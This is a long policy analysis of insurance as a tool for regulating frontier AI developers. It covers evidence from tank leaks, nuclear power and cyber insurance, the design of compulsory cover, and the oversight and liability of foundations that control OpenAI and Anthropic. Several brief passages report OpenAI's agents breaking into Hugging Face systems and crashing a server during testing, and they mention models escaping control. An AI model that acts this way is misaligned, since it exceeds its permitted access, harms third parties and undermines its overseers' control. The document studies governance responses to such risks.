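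| State | Cover after 1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | Public fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | Public fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to protect old tanks against corrosion. But Michigan's yearly rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch to private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Sites closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so closures do not explain the difference.

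Privately insured owners had an extra reason to hide leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums. The researchers doubt that many hid them, since inspectors would probably have found the leaks later and the penalty for not reporting one was $11,000 a day.

The estimate depends on how one compares the states. Michigan started with more leaks and slightly older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. On that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

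A more serious limitation for the debate over AI is that all of these stations had some kind of cover. The study shows that private insurance with risk-based prices did better than public cover at a flat fee, but it can't show whether insured owners took more care than uninsured ones would have. Tanks are also easier to assess than AI developers, because an insurer can learn a lot from a tank's age and material, while a developer may replace its main model several times a year.

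In a companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue that small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt and can ignore safety rules that regulators rarely enforce. Compulsory insurance may work better in such cases because the owner has to satisfy an insurer before anything goes wrong. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling, which Trout cites, also found that requiring insurance can improve outcomes when firms have too few assets to pay for the damage they do.

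Pollution insurance in China has a worse record. In 2022, Shiyi Chen and colleagues reported evidence of moral hazard, with insured firms doing less to protect the environment. Beibei Shi and colleagues studied pollution emissions in 2023, and Trout reads their results as showing a weak improvement at best. Trout argues that this is because routine pollution consists of small, frequent harms, whereas insurance works better for catastrophic pollution, in which Trout includes leaks from storage tanks. But Trout elsewhere defines a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100 million, and the average tank leak in the Michigan study cost $125,000 to clean up. The Michigan study is therefore weak evidence about the disasters that matter most in the debate over frontier AI.

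Research on drivers is also mixed. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied drivers who let an insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once monitored. However, reckless drivers might never have agreed to monitoring.

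### Industries that became safer with insurance

Supporters of regulation by insurance also rely on histories of whole industries. These cover much larger risks than the tank study, but they usually lack a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement insurers caused.

Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells compulsory liability cover to reactor owners, employs nuclear engineers and inspects plants regularly. It uses the results to calculate an "Engineering Rating Factor", which raises or lowers each plant's premium. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) says that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90 per cent and gives insurers much of the credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own inspection body also supervised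 every one of those plants.

The premium discounts probably did little to make nuclear plants safer. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, so even a 40 per cent discount would save the owner only $440,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns more than twice that in a day. If insurers made plants safer, they probably did so mainly through engineers' advice and the owners' need to stay insured.

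Insurers' records may have done more than their premiums to make anaesthesia safer. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to study malpractice insurers' files on closed claims. The files revealed patterns that a single hospital would have struggled to see. Many of the worst injuries involved patients who had not been breathing properly, often without anyone noticing in time. Monitors that measure oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath became standard in the same period, and anaesthesia became much safer. However, doctors wrote the new standards, and drugs and training were improving too. Insurers of frontier AI developers would have far fewer claims to learn from, because there are only a few such developers.

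Older examples have similar problems. Trout notes that workplace injury rates in the United States halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers liable and insurers began sending safety engineers into factories. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90 per cent over the twentieth century, and insurers helped by funding crash tests and lobbying for compulsory airbags. But machinery, medicine, roads and safety laws also changed over the same periods.

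### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the main counterexample to the idea that insurance makes companies safer. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked, then reward companies that adopted them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to make companies more secure. Daniel Schwarcz had earlier questioned regulation by insurance with Abraham, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University.

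The argument begins with the weak data available to cyber insurers. Companies did not have to report most cyberattacks and often kept them secret, and attackers changed their methods as defences improved. After a surge in ransomware that they had not expected, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. AI companies have similar reasons to hide failures. A hacking victim may also never learn that the attacker used AI, and the incident will then be missing from any record of harm caused by AI.

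Insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires, which miss important details. For example, a company can truthfully say that it requires a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Because the answers were a poor guide to risk, most insurers set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security might therefore get no discount, which suggested that the spending was not worthwhile.

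*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, which Schwarcz and Wolff published in October 2025, gives more attention to lawyers and competition. The lawyers insurers provide after a cyberattack sometimes do not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, so even an insurer with thousands of claims may not know which safeguards work. Brokers and customers also push for quick, easy checks, so an insurer that insists on a thorough inspection can lose business to one that sends a questionnaire.

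Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI, because experts agree less about which safeguards work and few insurers employ people who could test a model. They make an exception for risks with plentiful, visible data, such as self-driving car crashes. They think insurers may be able to stay solvent with crude pricing, so an insurer can make money from AI policies without making anyone safer. They would prefer governments to require incident reports, audits and tests.

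CSIS views the same history more favourably. In its paper, it argues that Congress was too slow to regulate cybersecurity, so insurers' requirements largely determined how companies protected themselves. But it also says the market never developed a good way to verify that customers met those requirements, which is similar to Schwarcz and Wolff's view.

In his 2026 reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout says that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second login step. Cyber insurance is also profitable. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American insurers' losses were 32.4 per cent of their premiums. That figure shows only that insurers charged enough in total, which Schwarcz and Wolff accept they can do. Trout blames the later surge in claims on the COVID-19 pandemic, but Schwarcz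 and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic.

### Would a few very large customers be different?

An insurer that charges a small business $5,000 a year for cyber cover cannot afford to have experts examine the business's computers, but a frontier developer's premium could pay for much more. If a $2 billion policy cost $120 million a year, the insurer could spend a tenth of the premium, $12 million, on a permanent team of engineers. It could also test the developer's models directly, which costs far less than stress-testing a nuclear reactor.

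A single specialist insurer would also partly solve the competition problem, because developers could not switch to another insurer with easier checks. Strict liability would give lawyers less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, because victims could win compensation without proving it. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report some incidents to the state. A developer might still want to hide a damaging report from regulators, investors or a jury considering punitive damages.

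These differences make a thorough inspection affordable, but the inspectors would still need to know what to look for. Tank insurers knew that bare steel corrodes and fibreglass does not. Nobody has comparable evidence about which safeguards would prevent a model from escaping its developer's control, and an insurer with five or six customers would wait a long time to learn this from claims. Most people with the relevant expertise work for the developers. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the insurer, as nuclear companies have done for their own inspection body, but these engineers might be reluctant to fail a company they could later work for.

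Trout argues that even crude insurance pricing would help. If premiums rose with the scale of a developer's operations, developers would have a reason to slow down, although careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same. A tax could have much the same effect. The stronger reason to involve insurers is that they might learn to tell safe developers from dangerous ones, but there is little evidence yet that they could.

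### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

Developers that underestimate the risk, or that could not pay for a disaster anyway, have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. A law could require them to buy it, but Trout argues that the law's design would determine whether it did any good. This table compares the design Trout warns against with the one Trout recommends.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
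|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specified catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure and similar risks |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Financially strong insurers, but not pure captives |

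Under the broad mandate, Trout expects several insurers to compete for customers. These insurers would make only a modest effort to assess the risk, mostly wait for claims to come in, and exclude catastrophes if the law allowed it. The largest technology companies would insure themselves through pure captives, insurers that cover only their parent's group, so no outsider would have a reason to check the companies' work.

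Trout judges the broad mandate mainly by its effect on safety, but compulsory insurance can also help victims get paid. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS. A similar rule for businesses that use AI could help the tenant burned in the boiler explosion, if the heating company would otherwise have been uninsured. If AI insurance grows as *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts, many businesses will buy cover without being required to, but those with few assets to lose may not.

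Trout hopes that developers would form a mutual insurer under the narrow mandate. It would have only a few customers, all with very large policies, so it would have to study the risk before any claims arrived. Trout also wants the law to make the mutual search systematically for new threats, since insurers have coped badly with disasters they had not imagined. Trout's employer insures businesses that build or use AI agents, so it would probably gain more customers from the broad mandate that Trout opposes.

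### Who must insure, and for how much

The law would need to define "frontier developer" clearly. One possible starting point is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which covers general-purpose models that can cause catastrophic harm and were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A threshold like this leaves out small developers, which are the least able to pay for a disaster. If the law included them, Trout would let the required cover vary with the scale of their activity.

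The law would also have to require cover before a developer began training or testing a model that might be dangerous. A rule that applied only when a developer released a model would not have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

A $2 billion policy would be affordable. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that catastrophic cover might cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit each year, or $120 million to $200 million for $2 billion. Cyber cover usually costs far less, at 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the limit. But even $200 million would be 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate.

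The premium would do little to change a developer's behaviour. An uninsured developer with $20 billion of assets saves only $100 million a year by taking a $300 million precaution that halves the chance of a disaster. If it has $2 billion of cover, the precaution also cuts the insurer's expected loss by $10 million a year. Even if the insurer charged $200 million and halved the premium in return for the precaution, the developer would save only $200 million in total and would still decline. At premiums equal to the expected loss, it would need $40 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself, which is about twice what insurers could probably provide.

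The moral hazard would be small too. For a developer with $100 billion of assets, $2 billion of cover would reduce the value of the precaution only from $500 million to $490 million, even if the premium stayed the same. A narrow mandate of this size would therefore have to improve safety mainly through inspections and conditions, with the insurer requiring the developer to take the precaution or lose its cover.

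### If no insurer offers cover

Trout expects a few insurers to sell cover for catastrophes of a few hundred million dollars, but thinks the market would probably fail much above $500 million. If the law took effect before anyone sold $2 billion policies, developers would have to stop work or break the law.

Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they did not. In such an association, the government makes insurers provide cover together when the ordinary market will not. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and invest less in safety. Either would need to be ready to provide cover before the duty to insure began. Suspending the duty until cover became available would avoid a shutdown, but developers could then put off insurance by delaying the mutual.

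A legislature could also let developers set money aside for victims instead of buying insurance. Economists disagree about which works better for companies with too few assets. A $2 billion deposit would guarantee victims some money, and it would be less than 1 per cent of the roughly $240 billion that Anthropic may have. But Trout rejects both this option and pure captives because nobody outside the company would have to inspect its models.

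### Refusal as a private licence

If developers cannot legally operate without insurance, an insurer can shut one down by refusing to cover it. CSIS points out that many businesses already treat an activity they can't insure as effectively prohibited, because their customers or lenders insist on cover. A legal requirement would leave a developer with no way around the refusal.

An insurer deciding whether to approve a model would not weigh all the harms and benefits that a public regulator should. If a model could cause $1 trillion of damage but the policy limit is $2 billion, the insurer has only $2 billion at stake and might approve the model even if it is too dangerous for the public. It might also reject a model that would bring large public benefits, because its only gain would be the premium. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not democratically accountable, and that state insurance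 regulators generally don't decide which risks insurers cover. It responds that laws on new technology are often politically impossible to pass or out of date by the time they take effect.

A mandate could limit the insurer's power by requiring it to publish its conditions, accept any developer that meets them and explain each refusal. A developer that was refused could appeal to a public agency, which would need enough expertise to overrule the insurer. These protections would matter most if the insurer were a mutual, since a new developer might need approval from an insurer owned by its rivals. But if the agency always sided with the developer, the insurer's conditions would have little force.

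### Has anyone proposed such a law?

No well-known American bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The main proposals would change who can sue and for what. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which summarizes the model bill mentioned above, lists strict liability, civil penalties and a ban on contracts that shift a developer's liability to other companies. It does not list a duty to insure. The bill's threshold for catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, so a developer could owe billions of dollars without insurance to cover it.

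In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Trump administration also supports using legal liability to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026) expects this to cause disputes over who pays, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Broader liability would give developers more reason to buy insurance, even if it were not compulsory. Compulsory insurance would probably achieve little unless developers could also be held liable for harm, as Weil and Arnold have argued.

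### Lobbying and weaker public regulation

Insurers forced to cover AI disasters might lobby for laws that reduce developers' liability. Trout gives some reasons from history to worry less about this. Lawyers who represent injured people also lobby, and courts tend to award higher damages when they know that a defendant is insured. A study of the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign that insurers had influenced them. But a mutual owned by frontier developers would have much richer backers than most of those insurers had, and the developers would also want to limit their liability.

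A government that relies on insurers might also fail to build its own expertise. Trout accepts that this danger is real but argues that private and public regulation can support each other, as when car insurers pressed the government to require airbags. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the government spent years hoping insurers would collect data on cyberattacks. Congress did not pass a broad reporting law until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

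Trout also supports transparency rules, so the two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. A law requiring developers to buy insurance could also make them report serious incidents to both the insurer and a public agency. The agency would then have its own evidence if the insurer's checks proved too weak or the insurer stopped selling cover.

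## Developers and insurers owned or controlled by foundations

Some developers give power to bodies that are supposed to put the public ahead of profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and a group of trustees can elect most of Anthropic's directors. If these bodies make a developer more careful, its insurer could charge it less. A rich foundation might also pay victims when the developer can't, or put money into an insurer.

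### Ownership, appointments and approvals

A foundation can own shares in a company, appoint its directors or approve its decisions, and it may do one of these without the others. For example, a charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of Bosch, the German engineering company, but a separate trust holds most of the voting rights.

The OpenAI Foundation has all three powers. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT, after a restructuring in October 2025. This stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)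 valued the Foundation's shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. OpenAI (2026) reports that investors committed $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, so they received about 14 per cent of the company. If the Foundation bought no new shares, its stake fell to about 22 per cent. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports that a much smaller round in November valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, 22 per cent is worth about $275 billion.

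The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which lets it appoint and remove every director regardless of the size of its stake. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

These powers are among the commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms that California accepted instead:

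- On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
- The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and technology it reasonably needs.
- The safety committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director must also serve only on the Foundation's board.
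- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in who controls the company.

### How OpenAI has kept its commitments

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he said there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board had tried to do so at least once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors behind the dismissal then left the board.

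Some newer evidence suggests that the safety committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two model delays, caused others by asking for more information, and met no resistance.

The testimony appears in Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. Of OpenAI's 20 commitments covered in the review, it rates five as kept and another eight as presumed kept, mostly for lack of public information. It rates three as potentially broken: the rule on safety decisions, the duty to supply staff and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It rates the other four as partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

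The groups found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The committee's members work part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a hard test of this arrangement. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the break-in, but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the safety committee knew about any of this at the time. A committee that meets mainly to review releases could easily miss a danger that arises during testing.

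It is also unclear what the committee has a right to approve. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* explains that the attorneys general defined "safety and security issues" to include every decision by the committee's members. But OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders can't tell whether that right covers, for example, a large training run.

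When the review appeared, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two people who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Later in September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warns that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce loss-of-control risk to an acceptable level. If he stays off the company's board, the Foundation will have met the requirement for a second separate director, which fell due in late October.

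### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It has no financial stake because its special shares carry no economic rights, according to thezvi. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says the trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust does not run the company from day to day, so it could stop a release only by persuading or replacing the directors it elects.

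Separately, seven of Anthropic's founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

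Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust can elect most of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

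| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake in the developer | About 22%, by the estimate above | None |
| Directors it can appoint | All | A majority |
| How it could stop a release | Directly, through its safety committee | Through the directors it elects |
| Main doubt about its power | Its directors mostly run the company's board too | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it |

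The trust might make Anthropic more careful, but it has no stake in the company that it could use to pay victims.

### Could victims collect from a foundation?

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not normally owe a company's debts, protects a foundation like any other shareholder. If OpenAI Group owed victims $300 billion and could pay only $88 billion, the Foundation would not have to pay any of the other $212 billion.

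Courts occasionally set this protection aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They are most likely to do so when the owner has treated the company's money as its own, left the company with far too little capital or used it to commit fraud. In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them, but never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Such cases are particularly hard to win in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, and a company's inability to pay its debts is not enough to win one. Victims would struggle to argue that a company was a sham if it had raised well over $100 billion.

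**The foundation's own conduct.** Victims would have a better chance of recovering from the foundation if it had itself been careless. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a chemical plant in Michigan, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company could be directly liable if it had managed or directed the plant's handling of pollution, but not merely because it controlled the subsidiary that owned the plant.

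That case interpreted a federal pollution statute, but other courts have used similar reasoning in negligence cases. In 2007 the Illinois Supreme Court considered a fire that killed two refinery workers. It held that a parent company could be liable if it disregarded safety when it imposed a budget strategy on its subsidiary and gave specific directions. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court allowed Zambian villagers to sue the British parent of a copper mine, partly because the parent may have taken responsibility for the mine's environmental standards.

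The OpenAI Foundation is more involved in safety decisions than most shareholders are. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the restructuring envisions a "pretty active role" for the Foundation's safety committee. Suppose the company's researchers warn the committee that a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The committee approves the release without asking for more safeguards, and a criminal then uses the model in an attack. The victims' families could argue that the Foundation had taken on the job of protecting the public and done it carelessly. Their claim would be much weaker if the committee had never seen the warning.

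In *Bestfoods* the court said that people who sit on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary are generally presumed to be acting for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. This presumption could protect the Foundation if the directors it shares with OpenAI Group had approved a model in their role as OpenAI Group directors. It would help less if they had approved it as members of the safety committee, which belongs to the Foundation.

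These rules give a foundation a reason to avoid learning too much about safety. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general counter that incentive by requiring oversight. But the public generally can't sue a charity's directors for neglecting its mission, so enforcement depends mainly on the two states. Florida's suit against OpenAI and the Foundation may produce an early ruling on when the Foundation is liable for the company's products.

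### Why a developer's shares are a poor reserve

A foundation that owed victims money, or wanted to help them, might have little to give. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth exists on paper. If a disaster had halved OpenAI's share price soon after the restructuring, the Foundation's $130 billion holding would have fallen to $65 billion just as claims arrived. Quickly selling tens of billions of dollars of shares would have lowered the price further.

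In a bankruptcy, the Foundation's shares would be worth almost nothing. The table assumes that OpenAI's business, including its cash, is worth $1.25 trillion before a disaster, that it has no other debts, and that the Foundation owns 22 per cent.

| Disaster | Value of the business afterwards | Victims' claims | Claims the company can't pay | Value of the Foundation's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
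| Moderate | $1 trillion | $50 billion | None | $209 billion |
| Severe | $625 billion | $100 billion | None | $116 billion |
| Ruinous | $200 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion | Nothing |

The Foundation is very rich in the first two cases, but victims need its money only in the third, when it has nothing. The warrant would not help then, because it pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold.

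The Foundation could solve this problem by selling some shares in advance. If it put $50 billion into government bonds, it would still have that money after OpenAI went bankrupt. It would keep control of the company as long as it held its Class N stock. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* explains that American foundations generally have a legal duty to diversify their investments. However, a charity can have good reasons to keep a company it exists to control.

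Even then, the Foundation might prefer to spend the money on something else. Its priorities include research on diseases and reducing the harms of AI. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, and in March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

### Does foundation control make a company more careful?

In theory, a foundation could correct the judgment-proof problem, in which a company ignores damage it could never pay for. In the earlier example, a $300 million precaution halves a 1 per cent yearly chance of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the precaution is worth $440 million a year to a developer with $88 billion. A foundation whose mission is to benefit all of humanity should value it at $5 billion a year, because it should count everyone's losses. No liability policy on the market could give a developer as strong a reason to take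 care.

However, the OpenAI Foundation also gains when OpenAI grows. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation's stake would lose about $2.75 billion, more than twice what the Foundation planned to give away in a year. The warrant could encourage risk-taking, because it pays out only after an enormous success. To counter these incentives, the company's directors must ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions, but outsiders can rarely see why a board made a decision.

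Most research on foundation-controlled companies comes from northern Europe, especially Denmark, where foundations control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. In 2021 Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen published a study of more than 100 such Danish companies. Eldar and Ørberg cite it as evidence that these companies often perform well, even though nobody on a foundation's board profits personally from the company's success. Hansmann and Thomsen also found that companies did better when the foundation kept some distance from the managers, for example by having separate directors and offices. OpenAI's arrangement is nearly the opposite, because the boards of its foundation and company overlap.

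A 2018 study by Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite an estimate that 60 per cent of these companies last at least 40 years, compared with 10 per cent of others. That gap probably exaggerates the effect of foundation ownership, since founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful. A 2022 review by Thomsen and Nikolaos Kavadis describes a similar pattern of patient, financially cautious ownership.

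Low debt would help victims, because fewer lenders would compete with them in a bankruptcy. It would also leave a developer with more to lose. But these studies measure financial caution, and a company with little debt can still harm strangers. Bosch supplied software for the diesel cars that Volkswagen rigged to pass emissions tests. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly.

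The findings may not apply to AI for other reasons too. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish businesses that a foundation controls for income from those it controls to serve a social purpose. Foundations that want income tend to own companies with steady profits, such as makers of watches or essential medicines. OpenAI loses money and depends on outside investors, who may press for faster growth. Eldar and Ørberg think its restructuring moved it towards the income model, while the case for the Foundation's safety powers depends on the social-purpose model. They also argue that American law does little to protect nonprofits like OpenAI's from outside investors' influence.

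A foundation can intervene even in a company that had seemed stable. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and late 2025, as competitors gained ground in weight-loss drugs. Its foundation then forced out most of the independent directors, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair. The foundation acted because of commercial performance, not safety concerns.

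### What an underwriter would examine

An insurer should not give a developer a discount just because a foundation controls it. Suppose 60 per cent of a developer's expected losses come from models it releases, and a safety committee would stop one in five of the releases that would cause those losses. If each of those releases would cause equal losses, the committee would reduce the developer's total expected losses by 12 per cent. A committee that only approved decisions managers had already made would not reduce them.

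The underwriter could ask for records of the two delays that Kolter described, including what worried the committee, what the company changed and how much each delay cost. A committee that has delayed an important product at real expense is more credible than one that has only postponed a minor update. The underwriter should also find out whether the committee employs its own engineers or relies on briefings from the people whose work it is checking.

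A committee also needs to act quickly. OpenAI first linked the suspicious activity to its test ten days before it resumed the test after a crash. A committee could have intervened in that time only if staff were required to alert it and it had the power to stop tests as well as releases. An underwriter might make both a condition of cover.

Directors' other interests may be just as important as the number who sit on both boards, which is easy to check. A director whose own company relies on an OpenAI model could lose money if the committee withdrew it. The underwriter should also ask what would change if OpenAI went public, since the Foundation's rights depend partly on its Class N stock and partly on an unpublished contract. The equivalent question for Anthropic is how the trust's power will change when founders leave, and Thezvi expects it to grow.

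The standard general liability form, CG 00 01, covers a company's shareholders only for their liability as shareholders. This coverage might help a foundation if a court pierced the corporate veil, but probably not if the foundation's own safety committee was careless. A foundation that approves releases should buy its own liability insurance or ask the developer's insurer to name it in the policy.

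The committee's members also need protection from personal liability. A federal law shields unpaid volunteers at nonprofits from most claims of ordinary negligence, but not directors who receive more than token pay. Directors and officers insurance usually excludes claims for bodily injury, which victims of a catastrophe would bring. It may also exclude lawsuits between people or organisations covered by the same policy, such as a suit by the Foundation against the company's directors for hiding a danger.

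If the Foundation and the company share a $200 million policy limit and a shareholder lawsuit uses $180 million, the safety committee has only $20 million of coverage left. Members who fear for their own savings may hesitate to make controversial decisions, so a separate limit for them could be worth its cost. An underwriter would also notice Christiano's public warning. It shows that a committee member takes the risk seriously, but a claimant could cite it as proof that the Foundation knew of the danger.

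### Foundations that already own insurers and testing companies

Foundations can own insurers as well as developers. Gjensidige, a large Norwegian insurer, began as a group of mutuals, and a foundation now owns about 62 per cent of it. The foundation passes dividends on to the insurer's customers. In Denmark, TryghedsGruppen owns just under half of the insurer Tryg. It is technically an association of customers, not a foundation, but it has a charitable arm that pays for beach lifeguards and promotes the use of defibrillators.

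Unlike an ordinary insurer, a charitable owner like Tryg's can welcome safety measures that also help its competitors' customers. A charitable owner of an AI insurer could similarly pay for research on controlling AI agents and publish the findings, even if most of the developers that used the findings bought their insurance elsewhere.

Nonprofits also own companies that test products. American insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories after its founding in 1894, because faulty electrical equipment was causing fires. Its successor, UL Solutions, sold shares to the public in 2024, but a nonprofit that writes safety standards still controls it. Lloyd's Register, a British company that inspects ships, belongs to a charity that funds research on engineering safety.

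Nonprofit ownership doesn't remove every conflict of interest. For example, UL's parent writes standards and benefits financially when companies pay UL Solutions for tests. These organisations also mostly deal with risks that engineers and insurers have studied for decades. Their nonprofit owners collect dividends in ordinary years, which is very different from promising to pay for a catastrophe.

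### Using foundation money to cover AI disasters

A foundation could own an insurer for frontier developers. This might solve one problem with a mutual insurer, whose members could be too lenient when inspecting one another. A foundation with no ties to the industry could appoint the insurer's directors. The insurer would also have no members to lose by refusing to cover a developer, whereas a mutual with five members would lose a fifth of them.

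The OpenAI Foundation would be a poor choice of owner. If its insurer covered OpenAI, the Foundation would control both the developer and the company inspecting it, much as a parent company controls a captive insurer. Rivals would be reluctant to show their unreleased models to an insurer owned by OpenAI's controlling shareholder. An independent foundation might be hard to find, because much new charitable wealth comes from AI. Anthropic's seven controlling founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times. At Anthropic's IPO price, the roughly 1.7 billion shares listed for them in the prospectus, including some options, were worth about $141 billion, so the pledge would come to about $113 billion.

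Under American tax law, a private foundation generally can't hold more than 20 per cent of a business without facing heavy taxes. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation, so it avoids this rule. But any charity can lose its tax exemption if selling ordinary commercial insurance makes up a substantial part of its activities. Owning a separate, taxable insurer would be safer.

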